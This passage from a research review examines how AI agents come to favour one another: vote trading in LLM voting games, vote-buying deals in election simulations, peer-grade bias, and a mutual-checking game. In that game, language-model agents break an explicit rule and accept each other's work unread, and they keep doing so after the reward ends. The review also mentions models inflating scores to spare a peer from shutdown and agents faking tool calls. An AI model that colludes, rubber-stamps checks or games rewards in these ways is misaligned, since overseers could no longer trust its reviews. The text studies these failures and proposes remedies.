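| Prisoner's Dilemma | Agents soon stopped giving and defected | Brief periods of cooperation, but poor results overall |
| Stag Hunt, where hunting together pays most but hunting alone is risky | Agents did not learn to hunt after seeing a partner cooperate | Partial success |
| Chicken, where each gains by daring unless both do | One agent exploited the other | Some improvement late in training |

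The free budget did somewhat better in the two-player games, whereas only paid gifts prevented the collapse in Harvest. The difference may come from Harvest's removal beam, which the two-player games lack. Part of the benefit of paid gifts was that agents learned to use the beam early.

Neither study measured whether a gift made a return gift more likely. Lupu and Precup's agents could not recognise a giver, and Kölle and colleagues hid the gift actions from the partner, so agents had little chance to learn to repay particular gifts. A setting where agents can identify givers would test this better. *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (2021) notes that gifts can create new equilibria in which an agent's behaviour depends on whether it has received a gift.

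### Tokens that outweigh the task

MATE did much better than gifting in the comparison by Kölle and colleagues. The version of MATE that predicts future rewards reached mutual cooperation in over 87% of Prisoner's Dilemma rounds. But MATE's tokens have a fixed value that must suit the game. Altmann and colleagues tested what happens when the game's rewards change during training while the token stays at 1.

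In one test, task rewards shrank to about 2% of their original size over 4,000 rounds of training. By the end, a coin was worth about 0.018 points, while two agents that exchanged tokens could still gain 2 points each in a single step, so the tokens could outweigh the task. Another test multiplied all task rewards by at least ten, which made the tokens too small to matter. Cooperation under MATE fell significantly in both tests, and the agents sometimes did worse than ordinary learners with no peer rewards. Tokens can therefore harm cooperation by being either too large or too small relative to the task rewards.

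*MEDIATE* (2024) and *Social Influence-Based Mutual Acknowledgement Token Exchange (Student Abstract)*, by Mizuno, Namikoshi and Sakurai, adjust the token automatically. Altmann and colleagues instead proposed DRIVE, in which agents compare rewards and the better-off agent compensates the worse-off one. If A defects and scores 0 while B cooperates and scores −3, DRIVE swaps their scores. If both cooperate, their scores don't change.

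With two agents, DRIVE's transfers leave the total reward unchanged, so a pair cannot inflate its joint score. Agents using DRIVE kept cooperating through most of the reward changes, though cooperation dipped temporarily when one test briefly reduced rewards to almost zero. However, DRIVE depends on agents reporting their rewards honestly, and an agent that misstates its rewards can penalise an honest partner.

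### Language models trained on each other's scores

Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *CoMAS*, trained language models on scores from fellow learners, without an answer key. In the main experiment, four copies of the small open model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct worked on 2,000 problems in mathematics, coding and science. The system chose a model at random for each role:

1. A solver answers the problem.
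2. An evaluator looks for mistakes in the answer.
3. A scorer reads both and gives the answer a mark s from 1 to 3.
4. The solver earns (s − 1)/2 and the evaluator earns (3 − s)/2. The scorer earns nothing, or loses 1 point if its mark is unreadable.

The solver and evaluator always share exactly 1 point. A generous mark for one reduces the other's reward, so generous marking cannot raise the group's average. After training, the models improved by 0.7 to 2.2 percentage points on seven standard tests when they answered alone.

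The reward formula used by Xue and colleagues forces the average reward for solvers and evaluators to be 0.5, even if the marks are wrong. An average that stayed near 0.5 is therefore not evidence of stable training, though they present it as a sign of it. A better check is the share of well-marked answers that were correct, which rose from 40% to 50% while the models' accuracy on the validation problems rose from 38% to 46%. If both figures cover the same problems, answers with good marks were only slightly more likely to be correct than answers picked at random.

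The researchers did measure inflation when they removed the scorer. Evaluators then judged answers directly. Solvers earned more reward when more evaluators approved, and evaluators earned more when they agreed with each other. The average reward rose from about 0.8 towards the maximum of 1 as the models learned to approve everything, but their average test results ended slightly below those of untrained models. In one example, two evaluators approved an answer of 0.95 volts to a physics problem whose correct answer is about 16 microvolts.

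Removing the evaluator instead made scorers steadily harsher. One gave the lowest mark to a chemistry answer that was within 1% of the correct value. Peer scores can therefore become too harsh as well as too generous when nothing ties them to correct answers.

The inflation was group-wide and did not require any model to return a favour. Each model was both solver and evaluator, and approving everything was rewarded in both roles, so they all had the same incentive to do it. Xue and colleagues did not measure whether particular pairs favoured each other, and their prompts did not name the author of an answer. To test for reciprocal voting, researchers would need to tell the models who wrote each answer, then check whether A marks B more generously after receiving a generous mark from B.

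## Language models that vote on and grade one another

A language model can return a favour without extra training if its prompt shows who voted for it earlier. In *NomicLaw*, Hota and Jokinen (2025) gave groups of models such a record and found that groups made up of copies of one model returned votes far more often than mixed groups did. Much of that difference could come from group size and from agents' votes for themselves, rather than from reciprocal voting.

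### The NomicLaw game

The models draft rules for legal dilemmas about AI, such as a collision involving a self-driving car. A game lasts five rounds. In each round, every agent proposes a rule, argues for it and votes for one proposal, which can be its own. The agent whose proposal wins earns 10 points, and agents that tie earn 5 each. Every agent can see all earlier proposals, arguments, votes and scores.

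Hota and Jokinen used ten open models, including DeepSeek-R1 and two versions each of Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. Their mixed groups had ten agents, one for each model, while their same-model groups had five copies of one model.

| | Mixed groups of ten | Five copies of one model |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 24 | 40 |
| Votes | 1,200 | 1,000 |
| Reciprocity index | 0.16 | 0.45 |
| Edge density | 0.11 | 0.25 |
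| Agents that repeated their previous vote | 28% | 57% |
| Highest rate of self-voting by any model | 44% | 87% |

Two agents have little reason to swap votes in this game. In the ten-agent pool, A needed B's vote because A could not vote for itself. Here A can, and B's vote counts for no more than A's own, so two agents that vote for each other get the same tally as two that vote for themselves.

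A pair could instead put both votes behind one partner's proposal and take turns. If everyone else votes for themselves, two votes win the round, and each partner averages 5 points. But each would also earn 5 points if everyone voted for themselves and tied. In a group of five, that tie is worth 25 points in total, compared with 10 when somebody wins, so the rules reward a tie more than trading votes.

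### How many votes would return by chance?

The *reciprocity index* is the share of opportunities in which an agent votes for someone who supported it in the previous round. An agent that votes at random would score 0.10 on average when choosing among ten proposals and 0.20 when choosing among five, so the difference in group size alone accounts for 0.10 of the 0.29 gap between the two kinds of group.

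Those levels assume that every earlier vote counts as a separate opportunity to return a vote. The published definition could also mean one opportunity for each round in which an agent had any supporters, so an agent with three supporters could return a vote by voting for any of them. Random voting would then score about 0.15 in groups of ten and 0.30 in groups of five, and the mixed groups' score of 0.16 would be almost exactly what is expected by chance.

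Self-votes could matter even more, and the edge densities suggest that they were included in the calculations. *Edge density* is the share of possible links that votes fill. Because each agent casts one vote, a group of five fills 5 of 20 possible links, or 0.25, and the pool of ten fills 10 of 90, or 0.11. Hota and Jokinen interpret the higher density of same-model groups as a sign that their members endorse one another more, but the difference follows from group size. The one-vote rule also explains why the reported densities did not vary at all, provided that self-votes counted as links. Otherwise, the density would have dropped whenever an agent voted for its own proposal.

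If the reciprocity index treats self-votes in the same way, an agent that votes for itself twice in a row has "returned" its own vote. Suppose that each of N agents votes for itself with probability s in every round, and otherwise picks one of the others at random. A share s of the earlier votes are then self-votes, which the agent repeats with probability s. The remaining 1 − s come from other agents, and each of those has a chance of (1 − s)/(N − 1) of getting a vote back. Counting each vote as one opportunity, the expected index is

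s² + (1 − s)²/(N − 1).

In a group of five, a self-voting rate of 65% gives an index of 0.45 even if the agents exchange no favours. Copies of Llama2 voted for themselves 87% of the time, copies of Qwen3 74% and copies of Gemma2 55%. In the mixed groups, most models voted for themselves between 15% and 33% of the time, and a rate of 25% gives an index of about 0.13. The high share of repeated votes in same-model groups is also consistent with agents repeatedly voting for their own proposals.

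If the index leaves self-votes out, the correction lowers the chance level instead. Agents that vote for themselves 65% of the time cast only 35% of their votes for others, so the chance of returning a particular vote in a group of five falls to about 0.09. A score of 0.45 would then be five times the chance level. Depending on how the scoring program handled self-votes, 0.45 is therefore either unremarkable or strong evidence that something links the votes. Hota and Jokinen have released their code and game records, so other researchers can check.

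### Popular proposals

A returned vote may also be unrelated to the earlier one. Suppose B votes for A's rule in the first round. In the second round B writes the best rule, and A votes for it along with most of the group. A's vote counts as a returned favour, although agents that B had not voted for made the same choice.

Popularity can inflate the whole index if each round counts as one opportunity to return a vote. An agent that received votes from every other member of the group will return a vote whichever member it votes for. Copies of the same model probably have similar preferences, so their votes may go to the same agent more often.

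A fairer test would compare A's vote with the votes of agents that B had not supported, just as the EBU compared the suspect Eurovision juries with the other countries' juries. A's vote for B is weak evidence of an exchange if 60% of those agents also voted for B, and much stronger evidence if none of them did.

The agents' stated reasons could also have shown whether they were repaying votes. Hota and Jokinen had two language models sort the reasons into ten legal themes, such as fairness, accountability and harm. No theme covered repaying support, so the sorting could not have revealed an agent that openly voted for B because B had voted for it. They also ran statistical tests only on the mixed groups, since each same-model group had played each dilemma only once. Their claim that similar models trade votes more therefore describes only those games, and some of the models were already old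 in 2025.

### Two workers who kept electing each other

Karten, Li and colleagues (2025) observed a more persistent pairing in *LLM Economist*. They had copies of a small Llama model play workers with different skills and political views. The workers decided how many hours to work, while a planner set tax rates and divided the revenue equally. At the end of each simulated tax year, candidates published their tax plans and the workers elected a planner.

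In one run with three workers, two repeatedly elected each other. Their utility scores, which rise with income and fall with effort and with dissatisfaction over taxes, were both about 8,000, while the third worker's was about 25% lower. Karten and colleagues describe this as a majority exploiting a minority.

The two workers voted for each other, but that does not show that either was returning a favour. Workers with similar incomes or politics might each prefer the other's plan to the third worker's, and would keep electing each other even if neither remembered the last election. If they did trade support, it would resemble logrolling, because the reward would come through policy. A planner cannot pay a supporter directly, since the same tax schedule and rebate apply to everyone.

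The third worker's lower utility is also hard to interpret, because the workers had different skills and their utilities would probably have differed under any planner. Karten and colleagues could measure the effect of the voting by rerunning the same three workers with a planner chosen at random each year. In a run with 100 workers, the planner changed almost every year, so the lasting pair may depend on the group being small enough for two votes to make a majority.

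### When a vote can buy a reward

A manager who can pay individual supporters has more to offer voters. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026), five agents play 20 rounds of a game in which they can contribute to a shared fund. Every five rounds they elect a manager, who can reward or punish each worker. For each token the manager spends on a reward, the worker receives three. Candidates can send private messages before the vote.

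Seyedin and colleagues compared an unpaid manager with one paid a salary of 5 tokens a round. The table shows how many private deals each model offered per 100 agent-rounds. An agent-round is one agent playing one round.

| Model | Unpaid manager | Paid manager |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.0 | 23.8 |
| Qwen Plus | 12.0 | 26.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 7.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0 | 4.2 |
| Grok 3 | 0 | 1.4 |
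| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 |

The prompt told the models to maximise their own earnings and mentioned that candidates could send private deal messages, but no one told them to buy votes. Adding a salary was enough to lead three more models to make offers. These offers are attempts at explicit collusion.

Both sides kept their word in only 18% of the deals that the researchers could follow from promise to reward. The voter broke 39% and the manager broke 33%. A manager who has already won gains nothing immediately by rewarding a supporter, and a voter can promise the same vote to several candidates. Repeated elections should give both sides a reason to keep their promises, but a 20-round game has few elections, and the models knew each other only from that game.

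Even so, one loyal supporter could keep a manager in power. A manager that votes for itself and gets one other vote beats three challengers that each vote for themselves. Seyedin and colleagues found that same-model groups re-elected their first manager in all 27 elections, largely because the opposition split its votes. Mixed-model groups replaced the manager in 4 of 48 elections. Someone who saw only the results might suspect a collusion ring, but a split opposition is enough to explain them.

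The deal counts are rough. The researchers ran each set-up only five times and did not report margins of error. They used a language model to classify many of the messages and did not check its labels against human judgement.

### Grades when there is nothing to trade

Models can also favour particular peers when the grades bring no reward and the judges never see how others graded them. In *Agents-as-Peers*, Margalit, Avram and colleagues (2026) had each of 12 models write 35 questions. Every model answered all 420 questions and graded the answers from 1 to 10. Excluding self-grades, this produced 55,440 grades under each set of conditions.

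The researchers repeated the grading with the models' names visible and with the names hidden, shuffling the answers both times. Showing the names raised some models' grades and lowered others'. Judges had no earlier grades to reciprocate, so reputation or a preference for certain developers explains these changes better than vote trading does. The prompt told judges not to try to identify who wrote each answer, so names might have a stronger effect in systems without that instruction.

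The marks still contained useful information about quality. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, a model's average mark from its peers correlated with its accuracy at 0.90, compared with 0.54 for the marks models gave themselves. On the models' own questions, many of which have no single correct answer, peer marks correlated with one human reviewer's ratings at 0.52.

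Differences in strictness can look like mutual favour. Suppose models A and B give everyone a 9 while the other judges give everyone a 7. A and B then mark each other two points higher than anyone else marks them, although neither favours the other. A test for reciprocal grading should first subtract each judge's usual generosity and each author's usual quality. Margalit and colleagues corrected for strictness in two ways, and no model moved more than two places in the ranking. They did not report whether models that marked each other generously did so in both directions, which should be checked next.

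### Hiding the author's name

In *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how much a model's preference for its own work depends on seeing its own name. Five models wrote explanations of why some kinds of shop carry more payment risk than others. Each model then marked all five sets of explanations out of 10, once with the models' names shown and once with labels such as "Expert 1". Twenty-six people who work in payments also marked the same texts, without knowing which model had written them.

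The first two columns below show the difference between a model's mark for its own work and the average mark from the other four models. The last column shows how far the model's mark for its own work, with names visible, exceeded the human average.

| Model | Named | Anonymous | Compared with human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | −0.33 | −0.30 | −0.01 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.31 | −0.16 | +0.20 |
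| Perplexity Sonar | +0.21 | +0.15 | +0.79 |
| Grok 4 | +0.71 | +0.60 | +1.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.77 | +0.56 | +1.14 |

Anonymous marking reduced these differences by about a quarter on average but did not reverse any of them. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models have lasting habits as judges and do not simply reward their own names. However, even without a label, a model may recognise its own style, or prefer it without recognising it.

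GPT-5.1 and Claude appear modest about their own work when compared with the other models, but not when compared with human experts. The models' marks averaged 0.46 points above the experts', so a judge that agreed with the experts looked harsh beside the other models. Claude also marked GPT-5.1's work 0.33 points below the other judges' average, almost the same difference as for its own work, which suggests that it is strict in general more than self-critical.

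Hiding names would therefore remove only part of the favouritism in peer rewards. Two models with similar styles could still give each other high marks even if neither knew who had written what.

### Labels that split a group

A meaningless label can also produce favouritism, so similar style cannot explain all of it. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues, 2026), 9 to 25 agents from up to five model families had to agree on a leader. The group succeeded if at least 75% voted for the same candidate within 20 rounds. In each round, every agent voted and told two others how it had voted. No agent earned anything by supporting its own family.

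Del Giudice and colleagues recorded which agents adopted one another's choices, then divided the agents into clusters. They scored how closely the clusters matched the model families, with 0 for the match expected by chance and 1 for a perfect match. The score was between 0.02 and 0.08 when the agents saw no family names, and between 0.24 and 0.53 when they saw the true names.

The researchers then gave every agent a false family name without changing the underlying models. The clusters matched the false names (with scores of 0.18 to 0.35) much more closely than the true families. Colour labels such as teal and coral also split the groups, so the effect did not depend on any developer's reputation.

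In these clusters, agents followed the lead of peers with the same label, which is not quite the same as voting for those peers. The agents may have used shared labels to coordinate because nothing else distinguished the candidates. But visible labels reduced the success rate across the cooperative tasks from 96% to 81%.

Seyedin and colleagues, by contrast, found that revealing model names changed nothing in their game. But their mixed groups had only one agent from each family, so no agent had a peer with the same name to favour. The agents also almost always contributed to the shared fund before they knew the names, which left little room for improvement.

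If agents with the same label vote for each other, hiding the labels should break up the cluster, while hiding the votes should have little effect.

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026) reports that models grading another agent's work inflated the score when a low one would lead to that agent's shutdown. They did so more for agents that had cooperated well with them, which comes closer to returning a favour. A replication with four models found no significant difference when the peer was a human employee facing dismissal, which counts against a special loyalty to other AI systems.

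### Changing who appears to have voted

Researchers could separate these explanations by holding the proposals fixed and changing the voting record. A language model has no memory of a game beyond its prompt, so they can replay the same moment many times with different voting histories.

The experiment could use five agents with neutral names, and run as follows:

1. Take a real first round, in which A received one vote.
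2. Show A a record in which that vote came from B, while D voted for C.
3. Show a fresh copy of A the same record with B and D exchanged, so that D supported A and B supported C.
4. Give both copies identical second-round proposals from every agent, and ask each to vote.

A's score, A's number of votes and the wording of B's new proposal are the same in both versions. If A votes for B more often when B appears to have voted for A, the earlier vote caused the difference.

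| Explanation | Does A's vote for B depend on who supported A? | What should change A's vote instead |
|---|---|---|
| A returns favours | Yes | – |
| A prefers B's proposal | No | The text of the proposal |
| A favours agents with its own label | No | B's label |
| A gains by approving any work | No | The payment rule |

The last row matters most when agents check work and can accept or reject it, as when language-model agents approve one another's work. When each agent has only one vote, approving one proposal means not approving the others.

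A positive result could also occur because A takes B's vote as a sign of good judgement and expects B's next proposal to be better. To test this, researchers could keep the first-round proposal and B's vote on it the same, and change only whether the record lists A or C as the proposal's author. B would then have shown the same judgement in both versions, but A would have received a favour only in the version that lists A as the author.

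They could also tell half of the copies that the second round is the last. A model that calculates its advantage would then ignore B's vote, but one that returns favours out of habit might still reciprocate. Private messages should stay off so that any exchange of votes has to arise without an agreement.

The experiment would need about 600 votes, fewer than the 1,000 cast by the same-model groups in NomicLaw. With five proposals, A would vote for B about 20% of the time by chance, and about 300 votes in each version would give researchers an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 30%.

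## Language-model agents that approve each other's work

Agents that check each other's work can approve it without passing over anyone else, which agents with a single vote cannot do. In one closely studied game, pairs of language-model agents usually end up approving each other's work unread, and most do so without making a deal.

### The mutual-checking game

Shi, Zhang and Yang introduced the game in 2026. *PROVE*, by Luo, Fu and colleagues, and Cahyono's *Sticky Collusion* both build on it. Two agents, Alice and Bob, play ten episodes and remember everything from the earlier ones. An episode has five steps:

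1. Each agent solves its own task with software tools, such as deciding whether a short program has a bug. The system keeps a *log* of every tool call.
2. The agents exchange messages of up to 200 characters over five rounds.
3. Each agent accepts or rejects the other's work. The rule lets an agent accept only if it has received its partner's complete log.
4. The system pays both agents 10 points for each verdict that matches the truth, and tells them which verdicts were wrong.
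5. Each agent writes a private note about what it has learned.

The logs typically run to 3,000–17,000 characters, but five messages carry only about 1,000, so the complete log never arrives. The rule therefore requires both agents to reject everything, including correct work. Shi and colleagues call an episode collusive if both agents accept, and they found at least one such episode in 93.6% of runs across ten models.

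### Why accepting unread work pays

If the partner's work is correct with probability p, accepting it unread earns 10p points on average and rejecting it unread earns 10(1 − p), so accepting earns more points whenever p is above one half. The model that Luo and colleagues studied solved about 87% of its tasks, so accepting would earn about 8.7 points on average and rejecting about 1.3.

Because each correct verdict pays both agents, the two always earn the same amount. At 87% accuracy, the averages are:

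| Verdicts | Points for each agent |
|---|---|
| Both reject | 2.6 |
| One accepts, the other rejects | 10 |
| Both accept | 17.4 |

An agent gains 7.4 points by approving its partner's work, whatever the partner does. In donation-game terms, the giver's loss c is −7.4, so the agent has reason to approve even if it is impatient and expects no favour in return. It also gains 7.4 points when its partner approves its work, but the partner has its own reason to approve.

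At 95% accuracy, accepting gains an agent 9 points. An organiser could try to offset this by fining agents that accept faulty work. To work out how large the fine must be, Luo and colleagues let a correct verdict earn 1 and a wrong one lose 1, with an extra loss of λ for accepting faulty work. The average payoffs are then:

- Accept: p − (1 − p)(1 + λ)
- Reject: (1 − p) − p

Accepting no longer earns more once the fine λ reaches (4p − 2)/(1 − p). With p = 0.87 this is 1.48/0.13, or about 11. Faulty work is rare, so each fine must outweigh the gains from many correct guesses. The fine would have to rise to 36 at 95% accuracy and 196 at 99%.

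Accuracy alone doesn't predict how often a model breaks the rule, though. On the same ten sequences of tasks, Gemma 4 31B solved 86% of tasks and colluded in 14% of episodes, while Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 83.5% and colluded in 85%. Their incentives were almost identical, so models must also differ in how readily they break a rule for a reward.

The agents usually begin by following the rule. Qwen3.6-27B, the model that Luo and colleagues later trained, always rejected the work in the first episode, and the system then usually reported that this verdict was wrong. After one such report, 30% of agents accepted unread work in the next episode. Of the agents still rejecting work after three reports, 83% accepted unread work in the next episode. In the records that Shi and colleagues released, 98 of 100 agents running this model wrote a private note relaxing the rule before they first broke it.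 The notes may help cause the change, but the same feedback could prompt both the note and the next verdict.

### What keeps the approvals going

Cahyono tested whether agents would return to the rule once the original incentive was gone. The experiment used three models and a shorter version of the game, with two rounds of messages and only code-checking tasks. For each model, Cahyono saved 15 histories just after the pair had accepted each other's work for the second time, then resumed every history under several conditions. The table shows how often both agents accepted in the next four or five episodes.

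| Change to the game | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops without notice | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops and agents are told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Fine of 10 points for each unread acceptance | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Same fine, with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| One agent replaced, no reward | 0% | 0% | 0% |
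| One agent replaced, reward continues | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| Both agents replaced, reward continues | 12% | 79% | 16% |
| Reward stops, past messages deleted | 0% | 100% | 45% |
| Reward stops, reasons for verdicts deleted | 26% | 99% | 100% |
| Reward stops, private notes deleted | 66% | 100% | 90% |
| Reward stops, whole memory wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

**Ending the reward.** Pairs that had never received a reward did not collude in any of 450 episodes, so the reward was needed to start the collusion. Ending the reward did little to stop it. After a notice that the reward had ended, GPT-6-Luna colluded less in only 8 of its 15 histories, which could be chance. The result also depends on the task, since in a small follow-up with database searches, such a notice cut GPT-6-Luna's collusion to 1 episode in 25.

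**Fines.** The fine applied to every unread acceptance, so it should have removed the incentive to accept without reading at any level of accuracy. Accepting now earned 10p − 10, which is never more than the 10(1 − p) from rejecting. The two earn the same when the partner's work is correct, and rejecting earns more only when the work is faulty, so the average difference at 87% accuracy is 2.6 points. Agents that kept accepting for four episodes had little chance to discover this difference, which may explain why the fine alone had no clear effect. The message naming the violation worked much better with GPT-6-Luna, and less well with the other two models.

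**A new partner.** To replace an agent, Cahyono wiped its memory and left its partner's intact. After the reward stopped, the newcomer always rejected its partner's work, but the remaining agent still accepted work without reading it in 73% of its verdicts with GPT-6-Luna, 99% with DeepSeek and 56% with Gemini. The remaining agent may not have known about the rejections, because reports on verdicts stopped when the reward did. In another test, Cahyono told GPT-6-Luna that its partner was new and remembered nothing. It again accepted 73% of the time and mentioned the change in none of its 146 stated reasons. By contrast, the pricing programs that Calvano and colleagues trained lost most of their extra profit when they were paired with a new rival.

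If the reward continued, two of the models returned to mutual acceptance sooner with one experienced agent than with two fresh ones. This does not necessarily mean that the experienced agent influenced the newcomer, because both agents must accept for an episode to count and one was already willing. The newcomer's own acceptance rate was clearly higher than a fresh agent's only with Gemini, at 49% compared with 22%. Even when the newcomer came from a different model family, collusion returned within five episodes in 69 of 90 runs.

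Wiping both agents' memories ended collusion in every history, while deleting only one part of them usually did not. GPT-6-Luna's collusion seems to depend mainly on its memory of being rewarded. In a pilot with five histories, agents that could remember only their last five episodes colluded less as the rewarded episodes dropped out of memory, and then stopped. Six to ten episodes after the reward ended, agents with a full memory still colluded in 72% of episodes.

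Finally, Cahyono removed the message limit, so that messages could carry the log, and planted faults in Bob's work. Agents that had been colluding accepted the faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases, so they used the log once they had it. However, the experiment's settings list scripted delivery, which suggests that the log reached the reviewer automatically. When Luo and colleagues let agents send complete logs themselves, many didn't. Even by a lenient check that ignored formatting, their untrained model accepted work without the log in 35% of its verdicts. Agents that have to supply the evidence themselves may therefore break a rule even when they are able to follow it.

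Cahyono studied only pairs that began colluding within ten episodes. Pairs that took longer to start might also have stopped more easily, so these figures could overstate how persistent collusion generally is.

### Approval without an agreement

Some pairs made a deal. One Gemini agent proposed "let's agree to accept if our conclusions seem reasonable", and its partner agreed. But in 36 of the 45 histories, a language-model judge found no agreement in the episode when the agents first accepted each other's work. These were all 15 GPT-6-Luna histories, 11 of DeepSeek's and 10 of Gemini's.

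Mutual approval was just as persistent in these pairs. After the reward stopped without notice, the DeepSeek and Gemini pairs accepted each other's work in every episode, whether or not they had begun with an agreement. Even when they knew that the reward had ended, the Gemini pairs without an agreement accepted each other's work in 48 of 50 episodes. Searching the messages for a deal would therefore have missed most of the pairs.

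The judge looked at only one episode per history, so it could have missed an agreement made earlier or later. Collusion did seem to depend less on past messages when a pair had an agreement. When Cahyono deleted those messages, Gemini pairs with an agreement still colluded in 22 of 23 episodes, compared with 11 of 50 for the others. Cahyono suggests that the agents had repeated the agreement elsewhere in their memory, for example in the reasons for their verdicts. But the comparison includes only five Gemini histories that began with an agreement.

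### Rewarding evidence instead of outcomes

Luo and colleagues tried to change the agents and leave the game as it was. During training, Qwen3.6-27B saw the usual points and reports of wrong verdicts, but the training method adjusted the model according to a separate score:

| | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Complete log received, partner's work correct | +1 | −1 |
| Complete log received, partner's work faulty | −1 | +1 |
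| Complete log not received | −1 | 0 |

An agent without the log scores higher by rejecting work than by accepting it, however accurate its partner is, so the organiser doesn't need to estimate accuracy or set a fine. An agent that obtains the log and judges the work correctly earns more than one that never checks, even one that rejects everything.

The method compared each verdict with the same agent's verdict at the same point in other runs of the same tasks. It scored messages by the verdicts they made possible, and private notes by the agent's next verdict. It also rewarded agents for solving their own tasks. Without this reward, accuracy after four rounds of training was 80.8%, compared with 86.7% for the full method.

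After 192 training games, Luo and colleagues tested the model on ten new sequences of tasks. The number of episodes in which both agents accepted fell from 65 out of 100 to one. Accuracy hardly changed, at 86.5% compared with 87.0%. The improvement also held when they reworded the rule or changed the message limit.

The trained agents still received reports that most of their rejections were wrong, but they were less likely to relax the rule in response. The untrained model wrote a note relaxing the rule after 78% of such reports, and in 72% of those cases it broke the rule in the next episode. The trained model wrote such a note after 32% of reports, and broke the rule in the next episode in 9% of those cases.

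The researchers also paired a trained agent with an untrained one:

| Reviewer | Partner | Reviewer's verdicts that accepted unread work |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Untrained | 72.5% |
| Trained | Untrained | 8.5% |
| Untrained | Trained | 69.0% |
| Trained | Trained | 5.5% |

The third row is the best available evidence on whether these agents repay favours. The untrained agent's partner accepted its work only 8.5% of the time, and the system reported the partner's wrong verdicts after each episode. Yet the untrained agent accepted work almost as often as it did with a partner that usually accepted. An agent that approved work in return for approval should have stopped. The margin of error allows for a fall of up to 13.5 percentage points in its acceptance rate, so a weak tendency to reciprocate is possible.

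The rate fell to 1.0% only when the log could not arrive. When agents could send it, by the lenient check the trained model still accepted without it in 21% of verdicts, down from 35%. Training covered only one game and one rule, and a computer could check whether an agent had followed that rule. Luo and colleagues say the method does not cover rules whose evidence takes judgement to assess. The method also needs records that agents cannot forge, since agents in a 2026 incident at OpenAI faked tool calls in their own transcripts.

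### Is this collusion?

The agents broke a clear instruction in their prompt to maximise reward "while complying with the current verdict policy", although they could always have rejected the work. Their approvals also became worthless as a check. In the restricted game, the untrained model accepted faulty work in 10.5% of its verdicts.

On the other hand, agents that followed the rule would have had to reject everything, including the work that the untrained agents accepted, about 86% of which was correct. Cahyono considers accepting a summary a reasonable adaptation at first, and thinks the real problem is that agents keep doing it after the reward stops.

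The agents showed little sign of protecting each other. In one pilot, an auditor asked GPT-6-Luna agents whether they had received the complete log, and fined an agent's partner 10 points if the agent said no. Colluding agents had accepted work in 50 of 60 verdicts, but none lied to save their partner from the fine. In another test, Bob admitted that his answer might be wrong and asked Alice to accept it because he had accepted her last one. Colluding agents accepted wrong answers in only 2 of 27 such cases. In a Google DeepMind study of 100 agents working on mathematics problems, some agents also reported peers that cheated, according to *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026).

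Two trained agents did exchange favours in the one test episode in which they accepted each other's tasks. After seven episodes of rejection, one agent wrote that it might "simply accept her task if she accepts mine", then did so when its partner signalled approval. Both agents rejected again in the next episode.

The nine pairs that made a deal colluded explicitly, in the usual sense of the term. Calling the other 36 collusive, even tacitly, implies more cooperation than the evidence supports, because these agents mostly reacted to their own rewards. Of the four routes to mutual favour, a common incentive best explains how the approvals began, and each agent's memory explains why they continued.

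A small change to the scoring would test this more directly. If agents earned points only from their partner's verdict on their work, approving unread work would no longer benefit them by itself. Any mutual approval that still developed from a fresh start would be much stronger evidence of an exchange.

### Paying graders to agree

The mutual-checking game can reward correct verdicts because the researchers know the answers. An organiser who doesn't know them can reward graders according to how their reports relate to other graders' reports. *Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers* (Robertson, 2026) contrasts this approach, called *peer prediction*, with methods that compare reports with observed outcomes.

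The simplest version, *output agreement*, awards 1 point if two graders give the same verdict and nothing otherwise. Suppose that 87% of the work is good and each grader who reads it judges it correctly 90% of the time. Two honest graders agree in 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of cases. If both approve everything without reading it, they agree every time with less effort.

Honest grading can also break down without coordination. With these numbers, a grader who finds a fault should expect another honest grader to find one 56% of the time, so reporting it is worthwhile. If 95% of the work is good, that chance falls to 36%, because most apparent faults are the grader's own mistakes, and the grader would do better to approve the work even if everyone else were honest. As in the mutual-checking game, more accurate workers give graders more reason to approve everything.

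*Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, 2025) describes how graders can gradually come to approve everything. Suppose graders are supposed to approve work above a quality bar that is slightly below average. A grader who sees work just under the bar expects the other grader's impression to be closer to average, and therefore above the bar. The first grader approves the work, expecting the other to do the same. This lowers the bar in practice, and the same reasoning then applies to slightly worse work. For some common distributions of quality, the bar keeps falling until graders approve everything. If it starts above average, it rises until they reject everything.

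Training language models to agree can produce the same result. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a small model that earned a reward when its answer matched the majority of its own attempts. It eventually answered 0 to both a chemistry problem and a physics problem, even though its written reasoning contained the correct answers. It received the full reward each time. In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026), another small model mostly settled on the same letter for different multiple-choice questions. Each model was agreeing with itself, so neither case involved agents rewarding one another.

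One remedy, from Dasgupta and Ghosh, is to take how often two graders agree about the same piece of work and subtract how often their verdicts match on different pieces, which estimates the agreement that would occur by chance. The table applies this to the earlier example, in which 87% of the work is good. In the last row, both graders ignore quality and approve any essay whose first word begins with a letter from A to M, which we assume is true of half the essays.

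| What both graders do | Pay for agreement | Pay after subtracting chance agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Read the work and report honestly | 0.82 | 0.145 |
| Approve everything | 1 | 0 |
| Go by the first letter | 1 | 0.5 |

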